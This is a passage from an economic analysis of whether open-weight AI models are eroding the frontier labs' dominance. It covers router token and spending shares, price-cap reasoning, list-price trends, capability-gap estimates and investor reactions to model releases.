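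However, Databricks calculates this split only for models it hosts itself, so the split excludes requests that its gateway passes to outside providers. A company that used Claude through its own Anthropic account and Kimi through Databricks would show up as using only open models. Some of the increase may also reflect changes in the models available, since Kimi K3 came out only in mid-July.

Databricks publishes spending separately for closed developers and for open ones, so readers can't calculate how much of the total went to open models. The index is therefore good evidence that use changed rapidly, but it provides no evidence about whether revenue changed too.

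### Who is missing, and who counts too much

OpenRouter's traffic is unlikely to be representative of worldwide use, although Aubakirova and colleagues describe it that way. A company that wants only Claude has little reason to use a router, and Tunguz points out that requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google never enter OpenRouter's rankings. The investment firm Activant Capital estimates that OpenRouter handles 5–10% of the world's tokens and says the platform's customers are mostly start-ups and people in the early stages of experimenting. Large companies tend to buy through the big cloud providers. Aubakirova and colleagues also found a surprising amount of creative role-play, which is unlikely to be a large part of what businesses buy.

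These omissions could make a big difference. Suppose OpenRouter handles 10% of all tokens, and open models have 69% of those tokens and 19% of the rest, which is their share among the businesses in Menlo's 2026 report. Open models' share of the whole market would then be 0.1 × 69% + 0.9 × 19%, or 24%.

Router data leave out some usage that would raise the open share, including most use of self-hosted models. OpenRouter also doesn't host fine-tuned models, which Activant says make up 95% of the tokens at Fireworks, the American host that Cursor uses. Fireworks claims to process 25 trillion tokens a day, which Activant puts at about nine times OpenRouter's volume. Using Taboga's estimate of OpenRouter's volume for July, it would be only three times. Either way, the best-known public ranking misses a lot of open-model use. It is therefore uncertain whether router data overstate or understate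 the open share of tokens. For the share of spending, the frontier labs' direct sales, which the routers also miss, probably matter much more than the missing open-model use.

Agents also make token counts a less reliable measure of how many tasks models perform, because an agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task. In its May index, Vercel put agentic work at 59% of its tokens, and Menlo puts agents' share on OpenRouter at about 80%. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request on Vercel as Kimi K2.5 because customers gave it longer jobs. Models also differ in how much they write for the same task. Taboga notes that Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on one standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. If open models needed twice as many tokens per task as closed ones, their 56% share of tokens would represent only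 39% of tasks.

A few heavy users can also move the totals. In June, open models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers was running an open model in production. The customer figure was that low even though it covered more models than the token share, including Qwen, GPT-OSS and models that other companies host.

All three platforms benefit if customers believe they need several models, because a customer who is happy with one lab doesn't need a router. OpenRouter takes a fee of roughly 5% on token spending, while Vercel sells its gateway as part of a larger developer platform, according to Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*. Databricks promotes Kimi K3 to its customers as offering frontier-level quality at a fraction of the cost. OpenRouter's interest is more mixed, since it earns less per token when customers choose a cheap model. These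 interests are a reason to be cautious about which numbers the companies headline, but little reason to doubt the counts themselves. Vercel, after all, gives its spending figures as much prominence as its token figures.

### Dispersal or dominance?

Supporters of open weights see the token counts as evidence that the market is opening up. DeepSeek went from less than 1% of Vercel's tokens in April to a quarter in July, and several developers have taken turns at the top of OpenRouter's open-model rankings. Tunguz quotes Friedrich Hayek's description of competition as a discovery procedure. Supporters now have some evidence from spending too. A rise from under 4% to 14% of spending in two months is hard to dismiss as the use of cheap tokens for work that nobody would have paid much for.

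Sceptics can point to Vercel's figures for coding, the gateway's largest use. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of coding tokens, but Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money. Vercel thinks DeepSeek and Anthropic's Opus models were never competing, and that price competition is happening "in the part of the market with the least money in it". Taboga adds that customers buy a whole service, not just weights. When Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand.

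The evidence so far favours the sceptics on dominance, but their case is weaker than it was in June, when open models were gaining share of tokens but almost none of spending. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 compete for some of the expensive work, and if models like them keep gaining, Anthropic's share of spending should eventually fall. In July, Google accounted for most of the share that the frontier labs lost.

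## Do falling prices and a narrower capability gap show competitive pressure?

Open-weight models could hold down the frontier labs' prices even if hardly anyone bought them, and market-share figures wouldn't show this effect. People who argue that open models have increased competition therefore also cite falling AI prices and the shrinking lead of closed models. The price of a given level of capability has fallen sharply, and open models now trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months. But the labs' own list prices have fallen much less, and the main economic studies don't show how much of any fall open models caused.

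### How a small rival can cap prices

A customer has a reason to leave a closed model once its price exceeds the sum of three things:

Price cap = open price + switching cost + value of the closed model's advantages

Suppose an open model costs $1 per million tokens, switching to it costs another $0.50 per million, and a customer thinks the closed model's better answers are worth an extra $1. The closed developer can charge that customer up to $2.50. If a new open release halves the quality difference, the cap drops to $2, and the developer may have to cut its price before any customers switch to the new model.

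The cap is low only if the open model is a close substitute, switching to it is easy, and several hosts compete to sell it. A single host could raise the open model's price.

Popular open models usually have several hosts. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) counted 16 for DeepSeek V3 on OpenRouter. Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, but they all charged the same price, which suggests Anthropic sets it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 in about a year. Less popular models have much less competition. Only 14 open models had ten or more hosts, while 137 had just one.

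The cap probably affects some customers more than others. In the theory set out in *How should AI be priced?*, a Toulouse School of Economics paper, customers who gain little from AI take the cheap open model and those who gain most stay with the premium closed one. The closed firm does best by cutting prices for the customers in between.

### Three measures of price

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fastest. Mozilla tracks the cheapest model that performs about as well as GPT-4 and finds a roughly 60-fold fall in 45 months, or about threefold per year. Demirer and colleagues estimate a 1,000-fold fall in two years. They use the lowest input price in each band of a capability index, while Mozilla blends input and output prices. One very cheap model that few people use can determine either figure.

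The list prices of leading models have not collapsed in this way. The prices below are per million tokens. The January 2025 and July 2026 prices come from Taboga, and the October 2026 prices come from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

| Date | Model | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1-preview | closed | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | $3.00 | $15.00 |
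| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | open | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | closed | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | open | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | $2.00 | $10.00 |

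Fable 5 cost more than three times as much per token in July 2026 as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 18 months earlier. The October prices are lower. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 4.8 did, and the price of OpenAI's Sol models fell by at least 60%. Sol may no longer be the same grade of product, though, because OpenAI now has a separate Astra line. Those who see competitive pressure can point out that these cuts followed the release of Kimi K3. But the best open models have become more expensive. DeepSeek R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1-preview, while Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol.

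The average price paid depends on what customers choose as well as on what sellers charge. Menlo's 2025 figures implied an average price of about $0.87 per million tokens for closed models, but the published percentages are rounded, so the true figure could be between about $0.76 and $1.00. By 2026 the closed-model average was $0.70, about 20% lower, while the open-model average had fallen 71%, from $0.45 to $0.13. The average for all models fell from $0.83 to $0.59.

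Some of that decline would have happened without any price cut. If the open and closed averages had both stayed at their 2025 levels, the growth of open models from 11% to 19% of tokens would still have lowered the overall average to $0.79. A shift in usage can also lower the average among closed models. Suppose a lab charges $5 for its large model and $0.50 for its small one. If the large model's share of tokens drops from 10% to 5%, the average falls from $0.95 to about $0.73, or 24%, with no change in either price. The whole 20% fall in Menlo's closed average could therefore be due to a shift towards smaller models.

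Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid for input on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million tokens throughout 2025, while the capability of the typical model in use rose by almost half. As capability became cheaper, customers seem to have bought better models instead of paying less per token.

Prices for open models can also rise. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. In principle, other hosts limit how much a developer can raise prices, because they can keep serving the same weights at the old price, but only if that price covers their costs. If DeepSeek had been selling at a loss, part of the earlier fall in prices could not have lasted. The increase doesn't seem to have driven customers back to closed models, since open models' share of tokens on Vercel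 continued to grow that autumn.

### How far behind are open models?

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the gap on a given day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap is the time since that date, and Epoch averages it across days. The standard for catching up is lenient. Epoch repeatedly resamples the test scores and recalculates the index, and the open model has to come out ahead in only 5% of those recalculations.

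Epoch AI found an average gap of four months from January to May 2026. The average would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score outright. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was an average of three months.

Nagle and Yue measured the gap in the other direction. For each week, they took the best closed model and counted the weeks until an open model matched it on a test of graduate-level science questions. This method shows more clearly how quickly the gap shrank during 2024.

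The estimated gap is longer for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives six to seven months for October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

In the latest overall estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, so buyers who avoid Chinese models face a gap almost twice as long.

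| Period | Estimate by | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | Nagle and Yue | science questions | 27 weeks |
| Second half of 2024 | Nagle and Yue | science questions | 17 weeks |
| First half of 2025 | Nagle and Yue | science questions | 13 weeks |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | overall | 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | overall | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | AISI | cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
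| October 2026 | Epoch AI | cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | overall | 93 days |

The gap roughly halved between early 2024 and early 2025, but these figures don't show clear narrowing since then. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for one model on one date, whereas Epoch's averages include the weeks just before a new open release, when the gap is longest.

All of these estimates may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that closed labs don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones.

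### Why a short gap can leave a large premium

A three-month capability gap is a poor guide to how much a customer would pay to avoid it. Suppose a task costs $1 on an open model and $5 on a closed one, and each failure wastes an hour of an engineer's time, worth $100. If the open model fails 20% of the time and the closed one 10%, the expected cost per task is $21 for the open model and $15 for the closed one. The closed model is the better buy at five times the price, and would remain so until its price reached $11 per task.

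Averages can also hide large differences on particular kinds of work. According to Mozilla, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work. Under the usual Elo formula, that means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Mozilla also estimates from task-length data that closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can. Either kind of model can handle shorter tasks, so buyers should keep paying a premium for closed models only on longer ones.

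Closed labs also keep improving their models. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, three points behind Opus 5.5 in first place. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New closed models or a change in the index could explain the wider gap. A customer who always wants the best model will keep buying closed ones whether the gap is three months or a year. The newsletter Interconnects similarly argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

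Supporters can fairly reply that most work doesn't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that even at the 90th percentile of OpenRouter's tokens, models scored only about 0.6 on a capability index where the best model scored over 0.7. A shorter gap also gives each closed model less time to earn a premium before an open one matches it.

Prices per token can also mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Taboga reports that running the same set of standard tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but running the tests cost only 29% less. The saving can also be larger than the difference in list prices. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2.11 per task, a little over a third of the cost of Opus 5.5, although Kimi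 is slower and gives longer answers.

### Do customers treat open models as substitutes?

In 2025 many customers paid more for models that scored worse. Nagle and Yue combined test scores with daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter for May to September. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both science questions and coding, and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Customers still used GPT-4.1 vastly more. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones. They stress that this is a correlation, since many other factors, such as reputation and reliability, also affect use.

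They then calculated that spending on OpenRouter would fall by about 70% if customers switched from closed models to open ones wherever an open model was both cheaper and better on the tests. The same reduction across the whole market would save $24.8 billion a year. This figure is doubtful because it assumes that OpenRouter is representative and that customers worldwide spent $35.1 billion on model APIs in 2025. Nagle and Yue extrapolated that spending total from Menlo's mid-year estimate. Menlo later put US enterprises' spending on all generative AI that year at about the same amount.

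Supporters see the potential savings as a sign of how much open models could still do as customers learn to use them. But the same result weakens the price-cap argument. OpenAI was able to charge eleven times as much for GPT-4.1 as Qwen cost, so Qwen didn't cap the price anywhere near its own. Either switching was expensive or customers valued something the tests didn't measure. Taboga's possible explanations include coding agents that companies have already connected to their systems, prompts tuned to one model, and contracts that make a supplier liable if something goes wrong.

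Demirer and colleagues studied substitution more directly, using OpenRouter data from July 2023 to December 2025 and company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud up to June 2025. On Azure, slightly more than half of companies used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work on one model. On OpenRouter, they tracked the use of leading models for 20 days before and after major releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model grew, while other developers' models lost almost no usage. But a 20-day window could easily miss slower changes, and all the OpenRouter releases they examined were of closed models.

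They also estimated how customers respond when hosts of the same open model charge different prices. Comparing hosts of one model on the same day, they found a price elasticity of −1.11, which means that a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens. This is surprisingly weak for an identical product. Taken literally, it would let a profit-maximising host charge about ten times its running cost:

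Price ÷ cost = 1.11 ÷ (1.11 − 1) ≈ 10

Companies that host freely available weights are unlikely to keep margins like that for long, so customers probably respond to prices much more strongly over months than over days. The estimate also covers only open models, so it doesn't measure how many customers would leave a closed model after a price rise.

Substitution may also depend on the kind of work. Demirer and colleagues calculated an HHI for each use on OpenRouter. It was nearly 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, but much lower for all uses combined. A model that competes well for one kind of work may therefore put little pressure on the leader in another.

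### Did open models cause the fall in prices?

Much of the fall in prices came before open models were close competitors. According to the Toulouse School of Economics, the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by about 90% in its first 16 months, to July 2024. An open model first caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4's predecessor, that same month, on SemiAnalysis's combined score from four tests. The early fall in prices must therefore have come mostly from cheaper computing, more efficient models and competition among closed labs, or from labs accepting lower profits to grow.

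Closed labs still compete with each other on low-priced models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December, and they attribute the drop to cheap closed models from xAI such as Grok Code Fast 1. In Taboga's comparison from July 2026, running the standard tests cost $640 with xAI's closed Grok 4.5 and $712 with the open GLM-5.2. Nagle and Yue calculated that if open models had disappeared in 2025, their users could have moved to closed models of at least equal quality for an extra amount equal to 1% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's total revenue. But they held closed prices constant, so their calculation leaves out how much closed labs would raise their prices without open competition, which is the effect that the price-cap argument is about.

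Closed labs made few cuts to their list prices until the end of 2025, which suggests that open releases did not force them to lower prices. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month after DeepSeek R1, and launched Claude 4 Sonnet later that year at almost the same price.

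This doesn't rule out competitive pressure, because a better model at the same price is still a better deal. Closed labs may respond to open rivals with new models instead of lower prices. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on the Intelligence Index. However, Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms the theory that labs hold back finished models to release at such moments.

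Nagle and Yue say only that cheap open models "likely" constrain closed prices, and they can't rule out other explanations such as predatory pricing. A better test would compare closed models that suddenly faced a strong open rival with similar ones that didn't.

### What share prices add

Investors reacted strongly to both DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the large losses were at different companies. Taboga compared share prices over a few days around each event. In January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% because DeepSeek's reported efficiency made investors doubt how many chips AI would need. In July 2026, Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and MiniMax, which also release open models, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0% and 1.8%.

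Taboga reads the July losses as a sign that another credible supplier hurts developers that sell little besides a model, while companies with their own customers, software and data centres are better protected. That fits the sceptics' view that open models mainly threaten one another. Supporters can answer that investors also lowered their valuation of OpenAI.

The evidence for either reading is weak. Both periods were during earnings season, and the second also coincided with a broader decline in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga didn't adjust for any of this and doesn't treat the price changes as effects of the releases. The OpenAI and Anthropic futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can distort prices, and the share price of a conglomerate such as Alphabet depends on far more than its AI models.

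Even a clean measurement would be weak evidence about concentration, because share prices reflect expected profits. If investors expected a price war to halve every lab's profits, all the labs would lose value, but their market shares and the HHI would stay the same. Bond prices are even harder to interpret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that long-term bond markets moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases, which could reflect investors' views on anything from economic growth to existential risk.
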